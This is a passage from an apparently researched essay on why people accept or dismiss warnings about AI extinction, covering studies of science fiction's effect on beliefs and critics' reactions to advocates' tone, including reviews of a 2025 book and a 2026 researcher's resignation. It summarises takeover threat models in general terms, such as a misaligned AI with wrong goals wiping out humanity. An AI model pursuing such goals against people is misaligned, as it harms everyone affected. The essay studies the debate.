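Films also tend to have a moment when the machine becomes self-aware and changes from a tool into an enemy. The safety argument doesn't require such a moment. A system may have had the wrong goal since its training, and greater capability only makes the consequences worse. Some versions of the argument include a very rapid jump in ability, but that doesn't mean the system becomes self-aware.

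The endings differ because, as Bostrom said, sudden extinction makes a dull film. But not every film fits the pattern. Eden counts *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* among the subtler and more rational portrayals. He thinks the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts something he can't stop, is a better guide than any *Terminator* film.

### Refuting the wrong version

Someone who hears that AI could wipe out humanity may fill in the details from a film, find a hole in the plot and reject the warning. The hole is often real. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, but Eden remarks that a body generates about as much as a potato and takes far more to maintain. That flaw has no bearing on the safety argument, which doesn't involve machines needing people for anything.

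A more common objection is that machines don't hate us, but people who warn about AI agree, so this can't be what divides the two sides. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that actual AI systems "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever".

People easily slide from "AI has no malice" to "AI has no goals", which is a different claim. Only the second contradicts a premise of the safety argument, and many of the researchers in Field's survey agreed with a version of it. Similarly, the claim that computers will never be capable enough contradicts the capability premise, whereas the claim that they will never be conscious does not affect the argument. The objection "we would fight back" works only for someone who has already rejected superintelligence,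 because it assumes two sides of roughly equal strength.

A person who mistakes a film's premise for part of an AI safety argument can name the premise they reject, so their mistake is closer to ignorance than to reflexive resistance.

Eden writes that critics often attack the plots of films, and that some have even attributed those plots to writers who had disowned them, but nobody has counted how often this happens. His two examples of the second error, both press articles, are too few to show that it is common. He also admits that philosophers and scientists have used films to illustrate what they mean. Newspapers and magazines have added to the confusion. Javorsky told Scientific American that in the early days of the institute's campaign, all the press coverage of it included a Terminator, so readers saw the film version along with the warning.

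### Three routes from a story to a belief

Researchers have proposed several ways in which fiction might influence what people think about technology. Three of them make different predictions.

According to cultivation theory, repeated exposure to the same portrayals slowly shapes people's beliefs. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1970s to explain the effects of watching a lot of television, and later researchers applied it to single genres. If it holds for AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should be more likely than those who watch little to see AI as the genre portrays it.

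Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Absorbed viewers have less attention left for questioning what the story implies, and may remember its events almost as if they had lived through them. On this account, a single film can change beliefs, and should change them most in the most absorbed viewers.

The remaining route is conversation. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) explain in *Envisioning AI futures* that people use a film title as shorthand and expect the listener to fill in the rest. They can do this without changing their beliefs, even with stories they find ridiculous or films they have never seen.

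### Heavy and light viewers

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using pop culture to scare the public. Young and Carpenter published their experiment in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that they would have films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's views.

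The label had no detectable effect, and answering the film questions first had none in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and among the most avid viewers, being reminded of films by those questions increased opposition further.

The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably caused the extra opposition among avid viewers, although an effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears in everybody. The general difference between heavy and light viewers is weaker evidence, because people choose what they watch. The null results don't rule out small effects, because with two groups of about 500 and opinion evenly split, a gap of less than about six percentage points would not be statistically significant. Still, when respondents explained their views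 in their own words, few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans were reacting mainly to the weapons themselves.

A study of attitudes toward AI in general found even less effect from viewing. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. It measured support for AI by averaging each person's answers on developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Questioning the same people twice makes it easier to separate the effect of viewing from opinions viewers already held.

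How often people watched science fiction did not predict their support for AI in March or any change in it by the autumn. Frequent viewers were also no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger when asked for the first thing that came to mind. Following technology news was more clearly related to opinion. People who did so nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favourable on a five-point scale, relative to people who rarely did. Science fiction seemed to matter in combination with other habits, as its link with support was more positive among people who followed technology news and more negative among those who often talked about technology. But adding these combinations to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

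Science fiction viewers are more enthusiastic than other people about some technologies. An online survey in February 2024 asked 1,015 US adults about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. Neither is possible yet, and fiction often shows both having frightening results. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. For terraforming, absorption in the stories helped explain the link, since frequent viewers reported more of it and absorbed viewers were more supportive. This is weak evidence for transportation, in which absorption in a story changes beliefs, because people who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored zero for absorption, so the measure partly counted viewing a second time. People who are already enthusiastic about new technology may also prefer the genre.

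These results are mixed. Heavy viewers were more hostile to autonomous weapons, no different in their views on AI and more favourable to uploading minds. A supporter of cultivation theory could explain this by saying that the genre portrays each technology differently. That may be right, but testing it would require measuring the portrayals first and using them to predict opinions.

### What one film changes

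In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two whole films. Of the 56 students in the final sample, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with his care robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly and how well such robots fitted their principles, and said whether they would use one. They answered the same questions online about 16 days later.

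The robot film raised the clarity of the students' ideas by a full point on a five-point scale, and two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points. Willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher in the robot group straight after the film and 0.12 points higher at the follow-up, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The sample was so small that the true immediate effect could have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds.

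Appel and colleagues describe an indirect path in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea tended to think the robots fit their principles better, and those who saw a better fit tended to be more willing to use one. The experiment shows cause and effect only for the first step. The others are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have given high ratings on every question. The researchers suggest that the path did not produce an overall change because a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off it.

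The experiment also gives little support to transportation, or absorption in a story, as the mechanism. The two films absorbed their audiences about equally (5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale), and the robot film's effect did not depend on how absorbed a student had been. The experiment does show that a film can have a lasting effect on what people can picture without measurably changing what they want. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile robot might have affected the students more than the friendly one did.

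Viewers may also keep science fiction partly separate from their knowledge of the world. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist David Rapp and others in which people read stories and then answered factual questions. Readers used information from the stories in their answers, but less of it when the setting was fantastic than when it was everyday.

### Films as shorthand

How often people mention fiction when they talk about AI depends heavily on how they are asked. In Cave and colleagues' survey, only 14 of 622 people (about 2%) mentioned fiction when asked to describe AI to a friend. Among Brewer and colleagues' respondents, 11% mentioned it when asked for the first thing that came to mind. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people interact with computers, quotes a study in which most participants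 described watching science fiction films when asked for their impressions of AI. In Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes, 50 of 60 people brought up science fiction unprompted.

People had more chances to mention a film in the long interviews, and a question about a terrible future is more likely to make them mention one than a request for a definition. Very few of the works people named in any of these studies were novels. Researchers have also mostly asked about films and television, so there is hardly any evidence on how novels affect beliefs about AI.

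Vicsek and Pinter interviewed non-STEM undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. About a third of the students used films as shorthand. One, asked to imagine a very negative future, replied only, "Like the Matrix!"

The references came from people with little interest in the genre. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. Eight said it had not influenced their ideas about AI, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Others had picked up the story of a machine takeover from friends or internet jokes.

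If people who never watch science fiction know its plots as well as fans do, studies that compare heavy and light viewers will miss any effect the stories have on everybody.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine one negative and one positive future with AI and robots, whether or not they thought either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected. The students imagined the negative futures easily and in detail. One described a civil war between humans and robots "when everything is in flames, and you're running away". Others spoke of machine dictatorship, or of people with nothing left to do, as in the cartoon *WALL-E*.

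Students described positive futures briefly and vaguely. They hoped for better healthcare, safer countries, or robots that would wash the dishes, and many of these futures looked like the present with more gadgets. Only a few students could connect a good future with a film, naming *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to dystopian plots being everywhere and utopian ones being rare. One student offered the same explanation, saying that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama.

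The interviews clearly show the gap but don't establish that films caused it. People might find disaster easier to describe than happiness on any subject. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a technology that appears in few films. The interviewers also asked about AI and robots together, which made robot wars a natural thing to mention.

The catastrophe described in AI safety arguments may also be hard to picture. It has no villain, no battle and perhaps no moment when anybody notices that things have gone wrong, so familiar plots are little help. A listener who tries to imagine it will probably think of the Terminator and judge that scenario instead.

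Several organisations want better stories about AI. The Future of Life Institute has run a competition to design worlds in which AI turns out well and has co-sponsored a contest for hopeful television scripts. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Such exercises could help people decide what they want from AI, but they wouldn't help anyone judge how dangerous it is, because hopeful stories are no better as evidence than frightening ones.

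### Fear or dismissal

The studies offer patchy evidence that fiction makes people more afraid, and almost no evidence on whether it makes them more dismissive. Most measured people's support for a technology or their willingness to use it. None tested whether people find a safety argument less believable because it resembles a film.

Cave and colleagues came closest to measuring fear. They surveyed 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, and showed those who had heard of AI eight statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated it on ten-point scales from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The table includes only ratings in the three points at either end of each scale.

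| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
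| Become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Make people prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Turn people more into machines than humans | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The researchers called the idea that computers might become more powerful than humans "Uprising", but respondents saw only the plain statement, which doesn't mention malice, robots, awakening or war. The statement is close to the safety argument's premise about capability. Nearly twice as many respondents thought it likely as unlikely, so this result gives little sign that the public dismisses the idea out of hand.

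The table also gives little support to the theory that people fear what the media have made familiar. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer the company of AI, but 51% found the idea concerning, the same share that was concerned by the much better-known idea that AI would replace people. The survey had no question about where people had heard these ideas, so it can't distinguish the effect of films from that of news or gossip.

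*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with film pictures, bears more directly on dismissal. It used the March 2020 sample of 1,936 Americans that Brewer and colleagues later followed up. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, others that it "could spell the end of humanity", others both, and the rest neither. Alongside the text, they saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains, or no picture. The villains were Ultron from the *Avengers* films and a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the AI that controls it.

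The pictures had no overall effect on support for AI, but their effect depended on the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful statement and saw Amazon's and Apple's assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw the film villains. The latter group was less favourable to AI than people who read the warning alone, but should have been more favourable if the Terminator had made the warning laughable. Each of the sixteen combinations had only about 120 people, so the picture's own contribution is uncertain, but the result doesn't suggest that it made the warning seem ridiculous. However, people may dislike AI more after seeing a Terminator without believing the warning any more.

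Vicsek and Pinter's students were not very dismissive either. Six of the 60 called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. More students placed the danger in the distant future, typically 100 to 200 years away. Such a student can accept that machines might one day take over and still see no reason to act now, which would fit the American polls in which many people expect extinction but few make it a priority. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. This is a plausible inference, but the two researchers did not test it by presenting such a concern to the students.

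Fiction can also help people dismiss other people's worries. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's images of AI and robots, describes the work of the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and analysed documents and media coverage. She concluded that science fiction gives scientists an alibi, because they can blame films for the public's fears about a technology and dismiss those fears without discussing them. This assumes that films affect the public strongly and simply, but Pintér finds that the effect is complex and depends on context. Blaming films would have been a mistake with Young and Carpenter's respondents, who mostly gave moral and tactical reasons for opposing autonomous weapons.

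## What critics object to in the advocates' tone

Critics who never mention science fiction films may still object to how advocates talk, finding them too certain, superior, obscure, alarmed or calm. Tone here means the parts of a message that a neutral paraphrase would remove while keeping the content, such as sarcasm, exclamation marks, displays of feeling and hints of what the speaker thinks of the audience.

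The invented sentence "Only a fool could fail to see that superhuman AI would kill everyone" could be rephrased neutrally as "Superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone." A listener who objected only to the word "fool" would have no objection to the neutral version, but one who thinks the risk is small would object to both. Confidence is harder to classify than rudeness because a confident manner is part of the tone, but "almost certainly" is a claim about probability and remains in the neutral version.

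Reviewers complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, was too certain, condescending and obscure. The book explains why superintelligence would be dangerous, tells a story in which an AI called Sable wipes out humanity, and proposes a treaty to halt AI progress. The treaty would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and countries would enforce it with military strikes if necessary.

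### Total certainty

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence but expresses no doubt about what would follow. They are less certain on other points. The *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, quotes their answer to whether the next advance in AI will be the fatal one: "No, we are not sure at all." In the text, they also often limit their claim to a superintelligence built with techniques like today's, a condition the title omits.

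MIRI's overall estimate still seems very high. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander puts MIRI's probability that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99%, though he says they are cagey about the number. Reaching even 95% through the four premises would require giving them an average probability of nearly 99%.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, argues that the book does not justify this confidence. She thinks the confidence depends on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below the human level to far above it. If that happens, people will get one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, with nothing similar to practise on first. If progress is more gradual, they can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Collier found only two sentences on fast takeoff, both in the introduction, and no defence of it. Yudkowsky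 responded to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on it. She disagrees, because without some sudden break she finds it hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Collier says she seriously worries about superintelligence herself. Her complaint would apply equally to a modest, dry statement of the same thesis, so she is objecting to its content.

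### Condescension

Collier calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book "marginally less condescending" than their earlier writings. Her main example comes from a chapter on why an AI with alien values would kill people. They state the point in a few sentences, then say that they could end the chapter there, but that people find this "bitter pill" hard to swallow. Collier thinks they visibly resent having to defend something they consider obvious. Transformer calls the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". Grace Byron, reviewing the book for The Washington Post, compared it to a letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

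Yudkowsky and Soares write scornfully that developers' hopes of making AI safe, for example by making it care about truth, "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem". Collier objects that the developers simply have different beliefs about how AI will progress. Transformer's reviewer, who thinks many developers are careless, praises the passage as particularly incisive, which may be because readers notice contempt less when they share it.

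Condescension can also weaken an argument. The chapter that annoyed Collier answers five objections, such as that an AI might find humans useful or keep them as pets, but she points out that people had already made all five by 2008. She thinks the authors spent the book arguing with opponents who had bored them for decades, and so neglected to show why their case still holds for modern AI.

More moderate advocates can be condescending too. Alexander, who calls himself "a boring moderate" and puts his own p(doom) below 25%, writes that most people answer the case for AI danger with "insane moon epistemology". One of his examples is a person who demands an exact mathematical model of this danger but worries about AI bias without one. He admits that he reasons the same way about other alleged disasters, such as falling sperm counts. This makes the passage fairer, but a reader who had just raised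 one of those objections would probably still feel insulted.

### Parables and private jargon

Yudkowsky and Soares open their chapters with parables. In one, several gods play a game in which each looks after a kind of living thing. The hominid-god announces that it has nearly won, and the others point out that its apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god objects that nobody can think their way into orbit, since a species would first have to evolve a metabolism that makes rocket fuel. The parable supports the capability premise by reminding readers that intelligence gave humans powers nobody could have guessed from their bodies.

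Alexander called the parables "cute" and quoted this one at length. Byron thought they sometimes "read like gibberish, talking both down and up to the reader". Transformer found them often effective but needlessly self-conscious, and quoted an opening in which readers are told that nothing like this ever happened, "it being just a parable". A parable is no better evidence than a film. Support for this one comes from a fact outside the story, that a species without claws did reach the Moon.

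Transformer's reviewer considers the book's style a bigger problem than its content. The reviewer complains of tortuous sentences, "fantasy-novel flourishes" and technical terms that the book doesn't properly explain, such as "distillation" (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). Meanwhile, the book spends five pages on nuclear reactors and the Chernobyl accident.

A commenter under the review asked which of the book's arguments, if any, the reviewer disagreed with. The review does answer this, saying that the authors never satisfactorily explain why an AI with different goals would have to exterminate people, given that humans keep monkeys around. The commenter replied that more than half of primate species are endangered as a side effect of what humans do. The book's prose has no bearing on this disagreement, which is about whether such an AI would cause a catastrophe.

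### The case for bluntness

Some readers liked the writing. Alexander calls the book impressive and says he would feel comfortable recommending it to ordinary people. Another commenter under Transformer's review found it quite readable, but added that having read Yudkowsky's blog posts might be the reason. Transformer's reviewer concedes that style is a matter of taste and that even some critical reviews had called the book "extremely readable". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) recall that the book was an instant bestseller and won praise from people as different as the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Sales and praise don't show that the book changed anyone's mind, which would have to be tested with experiments on its arguments.

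MIRI's reason for writing this way is "moral clarity". It gave that answer when Alexander, who was helping to distribute grants for AI safety, asked why he should fund it rather than groups with more prestigious staff or a celebrity such as Geoffrey Hinton. Alexander says most people in the field see some chance of catastrophe, perhaps 5, 15 or 30%, and look for gradual improvements, which MIRI compares to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

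According to Alexander, both camps say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity. The moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of evasive language and ready to act on a plain warning.

If the authors believe that catastrophe is nearly certain, they can't moderate their claim without misleading readers. But they could drop the sneering, which isn't part of what they believe about AI. Alexander suggests a similar change to their remarks on military strikes. Arms control agreements commonly rest on a threat of force, so he would have said only that the treaty would work in the usual way. Transformer makes almost the same suggestion.

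### Alarm

Critics had called Yudkowsky alarmist well before the book. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He had declined to sign a recent open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that if people built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

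At a White House briefing the next day, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read out the line about everyone dying. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery.

Doocy's deadpan understatement was funny in itself, so the laughter is weak evidence for the advocates who sometimes cite it as a case of people laughing off the end of the world. The people who laughed had also heard only the conclusion, so they could not have been reacting to the argument. Officials' reactions had changed by September 2026, when Senator Ted Cruz called a similar warning "scary as hell".

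### The resignation of September 2026

That warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. His seven posts made roughly this argument, as quoted by paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, and other commentators:

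- Neither company was acting responsibly. Both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".
- The people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This was no marketing stunt, and many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears in the press "to sound sensible".
- People at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first.
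- A solution might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

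Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but did not propose to stop training models.

Coxon's critics mostly attacked his motives and credentials. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op" after another commentator, Parker Thayer, traced its early publicity to groups with shared funders. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job" (quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout, 2026). That remark omits Coxon's more than two years at OpenAI. Coxon's judgment of the companies can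 fairly be called definitive, but he had written only that AI "could" cause extinction.

Even people who suspected a campaign tended to think Coxon was sincere. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, judged his fear heartfelt and the publicity well orchestrated. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, agreed that Coxon had arranged press coverage beforehand but considered this normal practice.

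Ough wrote that Hubinger's post put the point "chirpily". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw the post as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios itself blamed the "probabilistic dialect" that researchers speak. People in a lab may say 10% to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that its next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

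Stanciuc (2026), however, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, credited Hubinger with speaking honestly instead of pretending that the company had the problem under control. Hubinger may also have used the exclamation mark to stress "really do" rather than to sound cheerful, since he was backing up Coxon's claim that the fear was not a marketing stunt.

### Calm about the apocalypse

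Wennerberg gave the fullest description of the calm that bothers people in an essay of November 2026. He thought Hubinger had reported possible extinction "as if it were a fun little factoid", much as Hubinger might have mentioned that many of his colleagues play the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Wennerberg also complained that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had buried a warning under paragraphs of dry qualifiers. Shlegeris had written that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would disrupt normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage such as war.

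Wennerberg accepts that these researchers mean what they say, and does not try to judge whether they are right. He thinks they have trained themselves to stay calm and study the problem, which looks very strange to most people. He writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed in a 10 to 50% chance of extinction next year. He finds the protest group Stop AI easier to understand. People might call its members mad, but nobody could doubt that they believe what they say. They have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and their posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

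His comparison exaggerates what the two researchers said. Hubinger's figure covered a decade, and a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. An American in their early sixties has roughly that risk of dying in a given year, and most of them don't panic about it. Everyone dying is far worse than one person dying, though, and Hubinger may not think the risk is evenly spread. Shlegeris gave a 20% risk for a single year, but that included outcomes short of extinction. Even so, people often live calmly with serious risks, especially when panicking would not help.

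Wennerberg also suspects that the advocates' calm conceals enjoyment of the apocalypse. He points to the AI Futures Project's preferred scenario, in which people count down to the arrival of superintelligence in 2040 at an "End Of The World Party" with champagne. This guess about motives would be hard to test.

### Opposite complaints about one message

Other readers found Coxon's and Hubinger's posts far too fearful. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill called the claims "ghoulish" and wrote that he had never seen technologists sow fear so irresponsibly. He compared the episode to a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a room full of students that a virus was spreading through their computers. People screamed and pulled out cables, and some lost their work the week before final exams. The comparison is unfair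 in one respect, because the pranksters knew there was no virus, while Cantrill accepts that Coxon is probably afraid himself. Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) described Coxon as breathing the factory's fumes. Marcus wrote that "doomers" attract billions in investment to AI companies every time they "scream" that AI will kill everyone.

One short post by Hubinger struck some readers as a cheerful bit of trivia and others as an irresponsible attempt to frighten the public. These were different readers, so the conflicting reactions don't make any one critic inconsistent. Wennerberg thinks the post's tone was too light for its claim. Cantrill is concerned about the effect on the public and thinks the claim should not have been made without much better evidence.

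No tone could please both Cantrill and Wennerberg. Cantrill would have liked Hubinger's post even less if it had sounded terrified, and adding careful qualifications would have repeated what Wennerberg disliked in Shlegeris. Saying less in public would also draw criticism, since Coxon's thread was an attack on executives for doing that. Hamiel, who calls the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous", would presumably reject it in any tone.

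Advocates could fix the condescension and jargon without offending other readers, since none of the reviewers complained that the book was too respectful or explained its terms too fully.

### Where the complaints reach the argument

Hubinger's "10%" drew an objection partly about tone and partly about substance. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a number from an "alignment science lead" sounds like an expert measurement, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He accepts that subjective probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants advocates to leave them out of public warnings and explain what could go wrong instead.

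Gold is right that a listener can't tell from the number alone how much evidence lies behind it. But Hubinger did write "I personally think", and leaving out the number would make the warning vaguer. "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million, and a government would act very differently in the two cases. An advocate can meet most of Gold's objection by giving the number, calling it a judgment and listing the reasons for it. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) similarly asks forecasters to define the event, state their assumptions and say which observations would change the forecast. He also warns that a "could" tends to get lost when others repeat the claim. It is lost in Marcus's own headline, which denies that AI "is going to" kill all humans by 2030, something Coxon had not predicted.

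Cantrill objects that Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how an AI would carry them out. Cantrill argues that engineering takes more than intelligence, because someone has to act in the physical world, and robots can't yet do that well enough. This argument disputes both the capability premise and the catastrophe premise, and it would be just as relevant whatever tone Coxon had used. Adding detail could also put readers off. Alexander thinks that the Sable story, which is full of detail, sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", and that each new twist gives readers another chance to find it crazy.

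How much alarm is reasonable depends on how large the danger is. Coxon's posts were restrained if Hubinger's estimate is about right, but they frightened many people for very little reason if the chance is one in a million. Anyone who calls the posts hysterical is therefore assuming a low probability, and has to defend it by objecting to one of the premises, as Cantrill at least tries to do.

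## What listeners infer about the speaker

Listeners who can't check an argument can still judge the person making it. Few people can work out for themselves whether an AI system might learn the wrong goals, but most have practice at noticing, partly from tone, when somebody is selling something or talking down to them. When people reject a claim because they dislike the tone, they have often first concluded something about the speaker, such as that the speaker is insincere or belongs to a cult.

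### How much the speaker's character counts

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how far such conclusions affect belief. They gave 439 students at US colleges twelve scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were either invented or too obscure for the students to have a view on. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims stood alone, and the other six were each followed by a sentence criticising the study or the researcher. The students rated every claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

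| Criticism | Average fall in support (points) |
|---|---|
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 |
| The study has a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 |
| The researcher has a financial interest in the result | 0.59 |
| Colleagues think the researcher is sloppy | 0.15 |
| The researcher's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 |

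The top four figures do not differ reliably from one another, and the bottom two do not differ reliably from zero. A financial interest did about as much damage to a claim as a missing control group.

The students had little to go on except the researcher's word, so they had good reason to care about motives. Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's word is worth. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and an honest expert would warn of it with 80% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should go up to about 17%:

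(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%

If a salesman would give a warning with 80% probability whether or not the danger is real, the warning provides no information, and a listener who thought the danger was 5% likely should stay at 5%. Distrust can justify ignoring a warning, but not lowering the estimate below 5%, unless the speaker is more likely to give the warning when there is no danger.

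### Calm and insincerity

Listeners who find Hubinger and his colleagues too calm may conclude that the researchers don't mean what they say, even though people rarely take a cancer doctor's calm voice as a sign that the doctor doubts the survival rates.

People's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their tone. *The Economics of p(doom)* contrasts industry leaders' high estimates of p(doom) with the "unabated" development at their companies. The leaders may believe in the danger and accept it, which would resolve the apparent contradiction. In *Facing AI extinction*, an essay New Scientist published in April 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger remarks that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone.

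Richard Seymour gives another explanation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks the talk of extinction is a fantasy, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe it. In his account, they reason that conscientious people have to build AI because otherwise worse people will. A listener may fairly suspect a rationalisation, since anyone who wants to build something dangerous can use this excuse, but people only need to rationalise taking a risk if they think there is one.

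Warning about AI's risks while continuing to build it counts more against executives than against their staff. An engineer who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks resigning would lower it to 9.99%, would make almost no difference to safety by resigning. A chief executive can change what a whole company does, so his decision to continue is stronger evidence of what he believes or how much risk he will accept.

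### The sales-pitch charge

Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, a commentary for Fortune, sets out the commercial reasoning most fully. It has four steps:

1. AI companies need enormous investment, and it will pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives.
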